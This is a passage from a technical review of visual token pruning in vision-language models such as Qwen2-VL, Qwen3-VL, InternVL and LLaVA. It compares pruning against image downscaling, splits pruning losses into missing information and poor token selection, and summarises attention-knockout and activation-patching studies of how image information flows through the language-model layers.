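Halving both sides of the image corresponds to a 75% reduction in visual tokens, and dividing them by three corresponds to 88.9%. The table gives relative performance over eight benchmarks: six of general questions, plus OCRBench and ChartQA, which contains questions about charts. VisionZip keeps tokens that receive a lot of attention in the vision encoder and merges the rest.

| Tokens removed | Smaller image | FastV | VisionZip | DART |
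|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| 88.9% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| 93.75% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| 99% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 45.4% |

The smaller image does best at every ratio. On OCRBench at 75%, it scores 64.9, compared with 52.5 for DART and 42.0 for FastV. That's surprising, because one would expect a selector that can keep the text at full resolution to do best on reading tasks. Across the six general benchmarks alone, the smaller image keeps 94.7% and FastV 90.4%.

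ChartQA shows the opposite pattern once the image gets very small. At 88.9% reduction, the smaller image scores 24.8 and VisionZip scores 48.4, compared with 81.6 without pruning. Shrinking the image by a factor of three in each direction makes a chart's labels illegible, while VisionZip can keep the tokens that contain them. At 75% reduction, the scores are close, at 65.0 and 66.9, presumably because most labels are still readable.

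These results distinguish redundancy between tokens, where some duplicate others, from redundancy in the input resolution, where the image has more detail than the task needs. A large photograph of a dog may have four times the detail a model needs to name the breed, even if no two of its tokens are duplicates, because each token can record different hairs. Shrinking the image removes this excess detail by spreading the same picture over fewer tokens, each of which covers a larger area. Pruning instead deletes some tokens, and their information is lost unless the remaining tokens duplicate it or have absorbed it through the encoder's attention.

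A smaller image also gives the language model a complete, evenly spaced grid like those it was trained on, whereas pruning leaves gaps. The difference between the smaller image, which keeps 91.0%, and FastV, which keeps 83.2%, therefore reflects both how much of the scene remains and how closely the input resembles the training data. The comparison shows that Qwen2-VL can often answer with a quarter of its usual tokens, but not that three quarters of the original tokens duplicated the rest.

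The redundancy in resolution is also limited. Cutting the token count by 75% lowers performance by 9% relative to the unpruned model. Cutting the remaining tokens by another 75%, for a total reduction of 93.75%, lowers the remaining performance by 22%. On ChartQA, the score falls from 81.6 to 65.0 after the first cut and to 12.7 after the second.

Liao and colleagues' results also cast doubt on DART's advantage over FastV. Their study and the original DART paper both tested the two methods on Qwen2-VL-7B with 88.9% of visual tokens removed. On the five benchmarks the papers share, FastV keeps about 85% of the unpruned model's performance in the DART paper and 84% in the later study, while DART falls from 89% to 83%. Two researchers, including DART's lead author, worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain DART's lower result. Image-size settings could,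 since the later study allows up to 3,072 tokens per image. Shrinking the image instead of pruning tokens keeps 90.5% on the same five benchmarks.

### Filtering out easy questions

Liao and colleagues conclude that many benchmark questions are too easy to show differences between compression methods, because a model can answer them from a blurry copy of the image. Their VTC-Bench framework filters such questions out of existing datasets. It first drops every question that the unpruned Qwen2-VL gets wrong. Then, for a given reduction ratio, it shrinks the image by the matching factor and reruns the model on the remaining questions. It labels the questions the model still answers correctly as simple and the rest as difficult, and scores pruning methods on the difficult ones.

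At a 75% token reduction, FastV averages 85.3% accuracy on the simple questions and 51.1% on the difficult ones across the eight benchmarks, while DART averages 85.5% and 53.6%. On the difficult OCRBench questions, accuracy is 29.1% with FastV and 40.2% with DART.

The scores on difficult questions show how much fine detail survives pruning. About half of the answers that depend on resolution are still correct with a quarter of the tokens, although lucky guesses on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions raise that share. Liao and colleagues also argue that the ranking reverses on difficult questions, which makes advanced pruning "not only effective but necessary". The test can't support this, because shrinking the image scores zero only because the filter selected exactly the questions it fails. Deleting tokens at random would also beat zero. A fair comparison would need questions chosen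 independently of both approaches, for example by asking people which ones need fine detail.

FastV gets about 15% of the simple questions wrong, even though a low-resolution copy of the image is enough to answer them. That copy uses as many tokens as FastV keeps, so these errors don't come from a shortage of tokens.

### Results from 2026 on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

Newer models with merged tokens retain about as much accuracy after pruning. In *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, on eleven benchmarks. With 20% of the visual tokens left, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 92.3% of its average accuracy under their method, F³A, compared with 91.1% under VisionZip, 89.0% under DivPrune and 87.1% under FastV. Across the six sizes, F³A kept between 92.3% and 95.9%, with no steady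 trend as the models grew.

Results on other model families are similar. At the same budget, F³A kept about 93% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with a little under 90% for FastV, and 93.6% on InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 88.8% for FastV.

Huang and colleagues also turn the usual measurement around and ask how many tokens a model needs to keep a given share of its performance. If A(ρ) is the accuracy with a fraction ρ of the tokens, they define

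r(τ) = the smallest ρ for which A(ρ)/A(1) ≥ τ,

and estimate it by drawing straight lines between the measured budgets. To keep 97%, Qwen3-VL needed 39.9% of its tokens on average with F³A. To keep 98%, it needed 52.1%. The last percentage point is expensive, so a statement that most tokens are redundant depends heavily on how much loss counts as acceptable.

F³A is named after the fruit fly optimisation algorithm, a search method that combines broad exploration with local refinement. It runs before the language model and scores each visual token's relevance to the question. It then selects promising 2 × 2 windows of tokens and, within them, favours well-supported tokens that differ from those already kept. It reserves 15% of the token budget for relevant areas that these two selection steps missed.

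The relevance score is harder to interpret than this description implies. F³A multiplies the visual token v and a text vector c, derived from the question, by fixed random matrices and compares the results:

score = ⟨A_v v, A_t c⟩,

with some masking and normalisation. Huang and colleagues never train these matrices. If the two are independent and their entries are equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected score is zero for every token and every question. Reversing the signs in A_t would reverse the ranking, and the reversed matrix was just as likely to be drawn. Such a score can't reliably identify the relevant part of an image. Changing the random seed moved average accuracy on three benchmarks by only about 0.2 points, which suggests that F³A's success may depend more on spreading its tokens across the image. On the other hand, removing the text cue lowered accuracy by 1.1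 to 3.0 points in an ablation on Qwen3-VL-8B.

Huang and colleagues compare F³A with four other methods, but not with random deletion, which would have helped settle this. Their average also contains no dedicated test of reading or documents. The closest tests include AI2D, which asks questions about diagrams, and RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. On Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 77.6 on AI2D and from 75.8 to 61.8 on RealWorldQA, while the POPE score fell only from 89.1 to 87.1. The 92% average therefore includes a loss of almost a fifth on RealWorldQA and probably overstates how well the model would read small print.

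### How much of the difference comes from merging?

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 lose more than LLaVA-1.5 under the same reduction ratio, but they differ from it in several ways besides merging.

With native resolution, the number of tokens left after pruning depends on the size of the image. Under UniPruneBench's limits, an 88.9% reduction leaves Qwen2.5-VL with 28 to 142 tokens, while LLaVA always has 64. Qwen2.5-VL is therefore at a disadvantage on a small photograph, but it keeps more tokens than LLaVA on a large page of text. The page may still need all of them, since LLaVA would have lost the small print by shrinking the page to 336 × 336 pixels before encoding.

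The gap is wider on text-heavy benchmarks. LLaVA scores 38.8 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, where random guessing scores about 25, and stays near 39 even when DivPrune removes 88.9% of its tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-3B falls from 68 to 52 on the same test. The table below gives relative performance on the other four shared datasets at a reduction of 88.9%.

| Selector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3-8B |
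|---|---|---|---|
| random | 90.4% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| DivPrune | 98.5% | 90.3% | 93.1% |

Under random deletion, excluding one text-heavy benchmark shrinks the gap to LLaVA from 8.6 points to 4.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 6.4 to 2.4 for InternVL3-8B. That benchmark accounts for at least half of the apparent difference in redundancy.

Higher unpruned scores can exaggerate a model's losses on general questions, as they may have done for MiniCPM-V in reading. Suppose a test has 60 questions about the gist of an image and 40 about details. A weak model correctly answers 55 gist questions and 6 detail questions, and a strong model answers 55 and 30. If pruning destroys half of each model's correct answers about details, the weak model keeps 58 of its 61 points, or 95%, and the strong model keeps 70 of 85, or 82%. On the English MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 70.2 after DivPrune removes 88.9%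 of its tokens, compared with 63.6 for LLaVA with nothing removed.

Measured redundancy also depends on the pruning method. FastV makes Qwen2-VL look more redundant than LLaVA, while DART makes it look slightly less redundant. DivPrune leaves LLaVA nearly unharmed but lowers the merging models' scores by 7% to 10% on the four tests above. Comparing connectors with FastV alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

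After these adjustments, a gap of roughly two to four points remains under random deletion and five to eight under DivPrune. Merging is a plausible cause, since it removes duplication inside each block and leaves DivPrune less to remove. But the encoders, training data and language models also differ, so even these smaller gaps can't be attributed to merging alone.

### Pruning before the connector

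The methods described so far remove tokens after the connector has merged them. DivPrune and F³A both choose among tokens that are ready for the language model's input, even though UniPruneBench classes DivPrune as a method that works in the vision encoder and F³A runs "before" the language model. ReDiPrune (2026) instead removes patch features before they reach the connector.

LLaVA's MLP converts each patch feature separately, so a patch that survives pruning yields the same token whether pruning happens before or after the MLP. The order can only affect which patches survive, because the selector compares patch features in one case and MLP outputs in the other.

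With a patch merger, it matters whether pruning happens before or after merging, because the merger's MLP takes all four features of a block as input, each in its own position. Suppose a selector keeps a random quarter of the patches in a 24 × 24 grid, 144 of 576, before merging. The chance of keeping all four patches in a block is about 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, so on average fewer than one of the grid's 144 blocks is complete. About 68% of blocks keep at least one patch. If the method fills the gaps with zeros or copies, the language model still receives around 98 tokens, most of them computed from inputs unlike anything in the merger's training. If the method instead packs the remaining patches into new groups of four, the language model receives 36 tokens, but each may combine patches from different parts of the image and no longer has a single position.

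Removing whole 2 × 2 blocks avoids the problem. The remaining tokens are the same as if those blocks had been pruned after the merger, so any gain in accuracy must come from choosing better blocks.

Features from before the merge could make it easier to choose which tokens to prune. In an invented example, a patch of sky has the feature (1, 0) and a patch with a small bird has (0, 1). If a connector averages three sky patches and one bird patch, the result is (0.75, 0.25), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to plain sky. A rule that removes near-duplicates would probably discard this token, and the bird with it. Before merging, the bird patch has a similarity of 0 to its neighbours, so a rule that scored each block by its most unusual patch would keep the block. The advantage is smaller for a merger that concatenates features, because the concatenated vector for this block has a similarity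 of 0.75 to that of an all-sky block, and the MLP may preserve or increase the difference.

To measure the benefit, a study would have to compare pruning before and after the merger, using the same selection rule and budget and removing whole blocks in both cases. UniPruneBench compares random deletion before the language model with random deletion after its second layer, but both versions act on merged tokens, so the comparison doesn't measure this benefit. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the two versions score within 0.2 points of each other at all three reduction ratios.

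Shrinking the image also reduces the number of patches before the connector, and it keeps every block complete. At a 75% reduction on Qwen2-VL, shrinking the image preserved 6.1 points more of the model's performance than VisionZip, the best pruning method that Liao and colleagues tested. The vision encoder also processes three quarters fewer patches, a saving that methods that prune after the encoder can't provide.

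## Whether losses come from missing information or poor token selection

A pruned model can fail on a question because no set of tokens within the budget would have been enough to answer it, or because the pruning method kept the wrong tokens. A better selector can help only in the second case.

### Splitting the loss

Let V be the full set of visual tokens for an image and A(S) the accuracy of the unchanged model when it receives only the subset S. If a selector picks the subset Ŝ with k tokens, and S* is the best subset of that size, the loss from pruning is

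A(V) − A(Ŝ) = [A(V) − A(S*)] + [A(S*) − A(Ŝ)].

The first bracket is the loss that no selector can avoid at this budget. The second is selector error.

Suppose a photograph of a shop produces four tokens and a user asks ten questions about it. Tokens A and B both show the shop's name, and either one is enough to answer four of the questions. Token C shows a price and answers three others, and token D shows a bicycle and answers two more. With all four tokens, the model answers nine questions correctly. If it can keep only two, the best choice is C with either A or B, which answers seven. A selector that favours text might keep A and B and answer only four. Of the five lost answers, two were unavoidable with only two tokens, and three were lost because the selector chose poorly. Picking two tokens at random would give 5.8 correct answers on average, more than this selector.

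Neither bracket includes detail that the connector discarded, because A(V) is already measured without it. The unavoidable loss can also include errors that don't come from missing information. The tokens in S* may contain an answer that the model can't extract because it never trained on such sparse input, and retraining can repair this kind of loss.

### Searching for a better subset

The best subset is hard to find. An image with 945 tokens has about 10²⁰⁴ subsets of 189 tokens, far too many to test. *How Much Can We Prune?* approximates the best one with an expensive search. For each image, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-SOL writes about 34 short questions with reference answers, and the search looks for a single subset that helps the tested model answer all of them. It scores a subset on one question as

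f(S) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L),

where L is the number of text tokens in the reference answer and each p is the probability that the model gives to the next one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6. The score can therefore detect small improvements that don't yet change the model's answer.

The search starts with no visual tokens. At each step it tries adding each remaining token separately, averages the scores over a random fifth of the questions, and keeps the token with the highest average. It stops when it has selected 30% of the tokens, and the subsets from earlier steps are used for smaller budgets. One document image with 945 tokens took 28 minutes on an NVIDIA H100, so the search is useful for measuring selector error but too slow for everyday pruning.

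The benchmarks' own questions are used only to test the result, not to score the subsets. The table shows relative performance for Qwen3-VL-4B on 180 images from nine benchmarks. The "best selector" is whichever of 14 pruning methods did best at a given budget.

| Tokens kept | FastV | Best selector | Searched subset | Share of the best selector's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.3% | 63.0% | 79.2% | 44% |
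| 10% | 55.6% | 73.1% | 89.2% | 60% |
| 20% | 70.7% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 77% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 58% |

With 20% of the tokens, the best selector loses 16.5% of the model's performance and the searched subset loses only 3.8%. About three quarters of the loss therefore comes from choosing the wrong tokens. With 5% of the tokens, more than half of the loss remains after the search.

On the full set of 900 images and 2,226 questions, the searched subsets also outscored the strongest selector, by an average of 10.1 points on Qwen3-VL-4B and 5.1 points on Gemma 4 E4B across six budgets. The clearest gains were on documents, infographics and charts. Much of the loss from pruning occurs on such images, so the heavy losses on reading tests reported for other merging models may also be partly avoidable.

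Some generated questions cover the same facts as the benchmark questions, which gives the search an unfair advantage. When the researchers removed those questions and repeated the search, performance at the 20% budget fell from 96.2% to 91.4%. The search still avoided about half of the best selector's loss. The drop may overstate the effect of the overlap, because removing questions also gives the search less guidance.

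The searched subsets aren't necessarily the best possible. Several selectors outperformed them on TextVQA with Qwen3-VL at larger budgets, and on MME with Gemma 4 at every budget tested. The search adds one token at a time, so it can miss two tokens that help only together, such as the two digits of a house number. In a separate comparison, scoring all the generated questions at every step, instead of a random fifth, lowered performance at the 20% budget from 96.6% to 83.0%. The researchers suspect that the search overfits to those questions when it uses all of them.

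The search recovered less of the loss on long descriptions. A judge model rated descriptions of the 180 images from 0 to 5. Those based on 20% of the tokens averaged 2.99, compared with 3.69 for those based on all tokens. A full description draws on more of the image than a short answer does, so missing information may account for more of this gap. But the search was designed for short answers, and one designed for descriptions might do better.

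*How Much Can We Prune?* concludes that a substantial part of the loss from current pruning methods comes from poor token selection and is recoverable. The results support this for the two models tested, but the search for better token subsets has access to reference answers that a practical selector won't have. Some of those subsets may be impossible to identify without the answers.

Qwen3-VL merges neighbouring patches and Gemma 4 pools them. Neither model has a learned-query connector like those in MiniCPM-V and BLIP-2, so it remains unknown how much of the loss on those two comes from poor token selection. In the CATP study, results on BLIP-2 varied widely between selection rules, which shows that selection matters but not how well the best subset of tokens would do.

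The search could run unchanged on query tokens because it doesn't need their positions. For BLIP-2, researchers could even find the best small subset by scoring every option. There are only 35,960 ways to keep four of its 32 queries, fewer than the about 228,000 subsets the search scored on the 945-token document image.

### Attention inside the vision encoder

Practical selectors use signals that take less compute, but some of these are harder to use with compressive connectors or newer encoders. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, has a [CLS] token that summarises the whole image, and the attention from [CLS] to each patch gives a ready-made importance score. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 20% of visual tokens received about 80% of this attention, while attention from the text was spread much more evenly.

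VisPruner keeps some tokens with high [CLS] attention and fills the rest of the token budget with tokens that differ from one another. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it retains 96.6% of the model's performance. Selecting by [CLS] attention alone beat random selection by 5% on TextVQA and 1.5% on POPE, and including the dissimilar tokens added another 2.3% and 3.6%.

Many newer encoders, including Qwen2.5-VL's, have no [CLS] token. A selector can instead average the attention each patch receives from the others, but this requires the full attention map. *ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) reports that the map can take more than 120 GB of memory on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The connector makes the problem worse, because the encoder processes four patches for each token that reaches the language model. A 4K image produces about 16,000 merged tokens from 64,000 patches, and one attention head's map of those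 patches takes about 8 GB at 16 bits per number. For the 945-token document image, it would take less than 30 MB. The missing [CLS] token is therefore mainly an obstacle for large images.

ERASE selects visual tokens using edges and varied brightness in the original pixels instead of encoder attention, then uses attention from the text to prune further inside the language model. It retains 95.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance with an average of 25% of the visual tokens per layer. On InternVL3-8B, whose encoder does have a [CLS] token, ERASE outperforms three methods that use encoder attention. The methods differ in other ways too, so this result doesn't establish that pixels are a better signal than attention.

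A patch score also has to be converted into a token score. With a patch merger, a selector can average the scores of the four patches in a block. Learned queries require an extra step, which Zhang and colleagues carried out for Qwen-VL by combining the encoder's attention with the connector's cross-attention. A simple way to do this is

score(i) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ aⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the weight that query i gives to patch j and aⱼ is the importance of that patch. A query that reads one important patch and many unimportant ones can still receive a low score, because the sum is a weighted average.

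With half of Qwen-VL's 256 tokens removed, VisPruner kept 96.4% of performance over five benchmarks and FastV kept 94.9%. The 1.5-point difference is direct evidence that poor token selection causes some of the loss in a model with learned queries. FastV's 5.1% loss is much larger than the 0.7% that Chen and colleagues measured on Qwen-VL-Chat at the same ratio. The newer five-benchmark comparison includes TextVQA, where FastV lowered the score from 63.8 to 58.2.

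### Attention from the text

Wen and colleagues criticised attention scores like FastV's for favouring tokens late in the sequence. In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) traced this bias to rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE encodes positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, which tends to give more weight to nearby tokens. The question comes after the image, so the last image patches receive extra attention simply because they are closer to it.

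Endo and colleagues tested a model with a one-to-one projector and removed 75% of its visual tokens after the third layer. The remaining tokens were on average 80.7% of the way down the image. The RefCOCO score for locating objects fell by 88.9%, to 6.7. Keeping an evenly spaced grid of patches instead gave a score of 33.3 and saved almost the same amount of computation. The score without pruning was about 60, so poor token selection caused roughly half of the loss.

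The problem barely affected scores on most other tests. On VSR, a set of true-or-false questions about spatial relations, the biased selector scored 63.3 and the grid 61.9. Endo and colleagues also deleted the rejected tokens before they reached the language model, so that they couldn't pass information to the others, and saw little or no further loss. The questions could evidently be answered from whatever part of the image remained, so a good score after pruning doesn't show that the selector found the relevant tokens.

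Removing RoPE from the ranking calculation raised the RefCOCO score to 15.3, still less than half the grid's score. Zhang and colleagues also found that removing the bias helped on every benchmark, but the corrected ranking still did worse than random deletion on some, particularly POPE. They attribute this to text attention being spread too evenly to single out important tokens.

Merged tokens usually keep the patches' row-by-row order, so the same bias can favour the bottom of the image. Models with separate row and column positions may behave differently. In a learned-query model, the bias would favour the same few queries in every image, regardless of what information they held. In MiniCPM-V, it would also favour the last slices of a large image. There appear to be no published measurements of this bias on query tokens.

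### Position and similarity

Because query tokens have no fixed place in the image, keeping every fourth one doesn't guarantee even coverage. A selector could estimate each query's position by averaging the positions of the patches it attends to, but a query that attends to two opposite corners would be placed in the centre.

Keeping evenly spaced tokens can work badly, even when the tokens are already merged. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, this method retained only 74.7% of Qwen3-VL-4B's performance at the 20% budget, nearly nine points less than the best selector. The method spaces tokens along the sequence instead of across the two-dimensional grid. If each row has 30 tokens, keeping every fifth one selects the same six columns in every row and drops the other 24.

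Similarity rules don't depend on position. FLoC, for example, chooses a subset S that maximises

G(S) = Σᵥ max_{u∈S} s(u, v),

where s(u, v) is the cosine similarity between tokens u and v. Each token in the image should have a close match among those that remain. FLoC was the strongest of the 14 selectors on Qwen3-VL, averaged over all budgets, and FastV was the weakest. On Gemma 4, however, the strongest was MustDrop, which uses attention from the question.

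Similarity rules work best when there are duplicates to remove. Once those are gone, the selector must still discard tokens to meet the budget, and a token that differs from the others isn't necessarily useful. This could explain why DART loses more on MiniCPM-V than on LLaVA, but missing information could also explain it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require searching for better subsets of tokens.

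### Wrong answers that pruning corrects

Average accuracy can also hide losses, because pruning sometimes turns wrong answers into right ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, separate the two effects. If α is the model's accuracy before pruning, its accuracy afterwards is

α − α · r(right → wrong) + (1 − α) · r(wrong → right),

where each r is the share of answers in that group that change. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If pruning spoils 60 of those answers and corrects 40 others, accuracy falls only from 60% to 58%, although the model has lost a tenth of its correct answers.

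Li and colleagues report that when Qwen3-VL-8B kept 20% of its visual tokens, answers changed from wrong to right at a rate of 7.76% and from right to wrong at a rate of 8.85%. If both rates are shares of all questions, accuracy fell by only about one point, although almost 9% of answers changed from right to wrong.

Pruning sometimes corrects a model's wrong answer by removing a misleading part of the image, but other corrections come from guessing based on the text. Li and colleagues looked at questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong with all its tokens but right in every random pruning trial. Without any image, the model could still answer about 45% of the questions corrected with 196 tokens left and 76% of those corrected with 16 left.

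They therefore propose scoring pruned models only on questions that the full model answers correctly. This score is also biased, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. If a model guesses on 80 questions with four options each, it gets about 20 right. If pruning just makes it guess again, about 15 of those 20 answers become wrong and about 15 of the other 60 become right. The proposed score counts only the 15 losses, although the model knew none of the answers.

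Li and colleagues also report that the new score reverses some rankings. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, the selector CDPruner has a higher relative accuracy than SparseVLM (96.9% compared with 88.1%), but SparseVLM preserves more of the originally correct answers (93.3% compared with 89.3%). SparseVLM's two figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that preserves 93.3% of its correct answers should have a relative accuracy of at least 93.3%, and any wrong answers it corrects can only raise that. Differences in how the benchmarks calculate scores may explain part of the gap, but the reversal needs confirmation.

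### When the choice of tokens matters

Li and colleagues identify questions that depend on token selection by randomly pruning each image's tokens ten times and counting how often the model still answers correctly. At 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 answers more than 80% of the questions in MMBench, POPE and MME correctly in at least eight of the ten trials. In TextVQA, it answers 48.5% of the questions correctly in no more than three. The gap between the best and worst selectors grows from 6.9 points on the easiest group of questions to 27.6 on the hardest. This supports the argument behind VTC-Bench that easy questions hide differences between methods.

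A simple model from the same paper shows why compression could make selection harder. If an image has M tokens, any one of N tokens is enough to answer a question, and random pruning keeps B, the chance of success is

p = 1 − C(M − N, B) / C(M, B),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the answer lies in a strip of two by five patches, and any of the ten is enough. Keeping 64 of 576 tokens at random succeeds about 70% of the time. After 2 × 2 merging, the strip covers three tokens if it lines up with the grid. Keeping 16 of 144 tokens, the same proportion, succeeds only 30% of the time.

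In this example, merging loses no information and a perfect selector would succeed in both cases, so the additional failures are all selector errors. The numbers are only illustrative, because real answers often need several tokens. But the same effect could explain part of UniPruneBench's finding that random deletion harms merging models more than LLaVA.

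## Which language-model layers read the visual tokens

FastV and DART delete visual tokens after the language model's second layer. How much harm this does depends partly on how much image information has already moved to the text positions. If those positions hold everything the answer needs, even a poor selector can delete visual tokens without harm. But a token that seems unimportant at layer 2 may be essential later if the model still uses the visual tokens twenty layers on.

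Studies from 2024 traced how image content moves through LLaVA. Later studies repeated parts of that work on models that merge patches and found that some of these models depend on their visual tokens in much deeper layers than LLaVA does.

### Blocking attention and swapping activations

Attention weights alone can't show which visual tokens a model uses, as LLaVA's heavily attended sink tokens illustrate. Image content can also reach the answer indirectly. For example, it may pass to a word in the question at layer 5, then from that word to the final position, where the model produces its answer, at layer 15, without the final position attending to the image. Researchers therefore intervene in the computation and check whether the answer changes.

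Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen pairs of positions. Before the softmax, each attention layer adds a mask value to the score of every pair of positions. This value is normally 0, or −∞ where a position would otherwise attend to a later one. Knockout also sets it to −∞ for the chosen pairs, such as every pair in which a question word attends to a visual token. The softmax then gives those pairs zero weight and scales up the remaining weights proportionally. If a word gave 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to other words and 20% to the system prompt, it now gives 60% to the words and 40% to the prompt. A drop in accuracy suggests that the answer depended on the blocked attention, although the larger weights elsewhere can also reduce accuracy somewhat.

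If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still have been using the path, because it can switch to another one. Activation patching addresses this problem by replacing content and leaving the connections in place. The researcher takes two images that have different answers to the same question, such as one with a circle on the left and one with a circle on the right. They run the model on both and save the hidden states (the vectors at each position and layer) from the second run. They then run the model on the first image again, but overwrite the states of one group of positions at one layer with the saved states. If the answer switches to "right", the later layers take the circle's location from that group.

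Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the switch with a restoration score,

(P_patched − P_original) / (P_second − P_original),

where each P is the probability of the second image's answer: in the patched run, in the run on the first image and in the run on the second. If "right" has a probability of 0.02 for the first image, 0.92 for the second and 0.65 after patching, the score is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70.

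### The two stages in LLaVA

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the main account of LLaVA in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They applied knockout to four LLaVA models and report mainly on the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. For each of six GQA question types, they used about 920 image-question pairs that the model answered correctly. They blocked a path in nine neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%.

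Blocking attention from the question to the image caused two separate drops. The larger one, about 60% on average, appeared when the blocked window was centred on layers 0 to 4. The second appeared around layer 10 and averaged about 21% on four of the question types. It was smaller on the other two, which ask what two objects have in common or whether certain objects are present. Because each window covers nine layers, the drop at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14, and the boundaries between stages are imprecise.

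To find out what image information moves at each stage, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues separated the patches containing objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question positions first receive general information about the whole image and then the details relevant to the question. Some of the first drop may instead reflect disturbed attention, because the patches blocked at that stage include any sink tokens outside the objects.

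The information gathered at the question positions then passes to the final position, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking this step lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on questions about an object's attributes. Blocking the final position's direct attention to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on open questions such as where the dog is in the picture. By about the middle of the network, the final position's hidden state already favoured the right word, with a probability between 20% and 70%. Much of the change after that was capitalising the word's first letter.

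On this account, pruning after layer 2 removes tokens before the question-specific stage begins. FastV's losses at a pruning ratio of one half must then be small because the surviving tokens can still supply the details.

### Middle layers in InternVL2

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with InternVL2-76B, whose connector merges patches. Both models described 80 COCO photographs, and GPT-4 compared the objects in each description produced under the knockout with those in the model's normal description. The F1 score combines the share of the normal description's objects that remain with the share of objects mentioned under the knockout that were also in the normal description. It reaches only about 0.8 even when the knockout hardly affects the model, because GPT-4 doesn't always match objects consistently.

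InternVL2 still scored 0.4 when the generated words couldn't attend to the image. For example, it named a cat in a sink but missed the tap and the toothpaste. The gist of the image must have reached the generated words through the prompt "describe the image". When the prompt couldn't attend to the image but the generated words could, the score was zero, and the output was often an apology for being unable to describe images.

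InternVL2-76B scored between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the ceiling, when only layers 20 to 40 had access to the image. Those layers are about a quarter of the network. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the equivalent range was layers 4 to 20, about half of the network. Kaduri and colleagues suspect the difference comes mainly from model size, since InternVL2-76B has more than ten times as many parameters.

The prompt positions can't replace the image entirely. In one test, InternVL2 processed an image once with a request for a description, then answered yes-or-no questions from MME using only the states stored from that pass. With the prompt's states alone, it answered 61.0% correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention at each layer raised this to 81.5%, compared with 84.8% for a model that processed the full image with every question. Most of InternVL2's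 merged tokens were evidently dispensable at this point. However, the model had already processed all of them once, so the test is weaker evidence about deleting tokens at the start.

### Two routes in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

Salazar and colleagues applied knockout and patching to Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and gave the most detail on Qwen3-VL. They used three tasks: naming an object, giving its position relative to another object, and giving its position in the image. Each task had a version with coloured shapes on a white background and one with natural images. For the position tasks on natural images, they made the second image by flipping the first left to right.

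They found that image content can reach the final position directly from the visual tokens or through the question, as in the LLaVA account. In one test they overwrote the question's states at every layer, so that the question carried one answer and the image another. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B gave the question's answer, and the percentage-point change in accuracy when knockout blocked a path at every layer.

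| Task | Images | Answers that follow the question's states | Image to question blocked | Image to final position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | natural | 3.3% | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Relative position | shapes | 98.0% | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| | natural | 91.4% | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Position in the image | shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | natural | 89.9% | −18.3 | +3.6 |

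The model got object names directly from the visual tokens and relative positions through the question. It got an object's position in the image directly for single shapes but through the question for natural images, perhaps because it first has to find the object among others. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the route through the question, while rewording the question without changing the task did not change the route. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B showed the same pattern.

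Knockout alone would have missed the direct route from the image to the final position. Blocking that route barely reduced performance, even on object naming, because the question positions held a copy of the same information. To confirm this, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's states from a run on the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B still named 81.9% of the natural objects correctly. LLaVA's final position may therefore use the direct route regularly, despite the earlier finding that it hardly needs the image.

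Patching shows only which of two conflicting sources prevails, so the other source may still contribute when the two agree. The sample for natural objects was also small, with 61 pairs, and every test concerned the word that decides the answer. The model might use the image differently when writing a long description.

The general pattern from patching held in InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, except that LLaVA also used the question route to locate single shapes. The models differed far more in the knockout results. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the path from image to question, LLaVA's accuracy at naming shapes fell by 75.5 points to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 lost no accuracy. LLaVA evidently could not rely on the direct route once the question positions were cut off from the image, although patching suggests that it normally takes the shape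 from the visual tokens.

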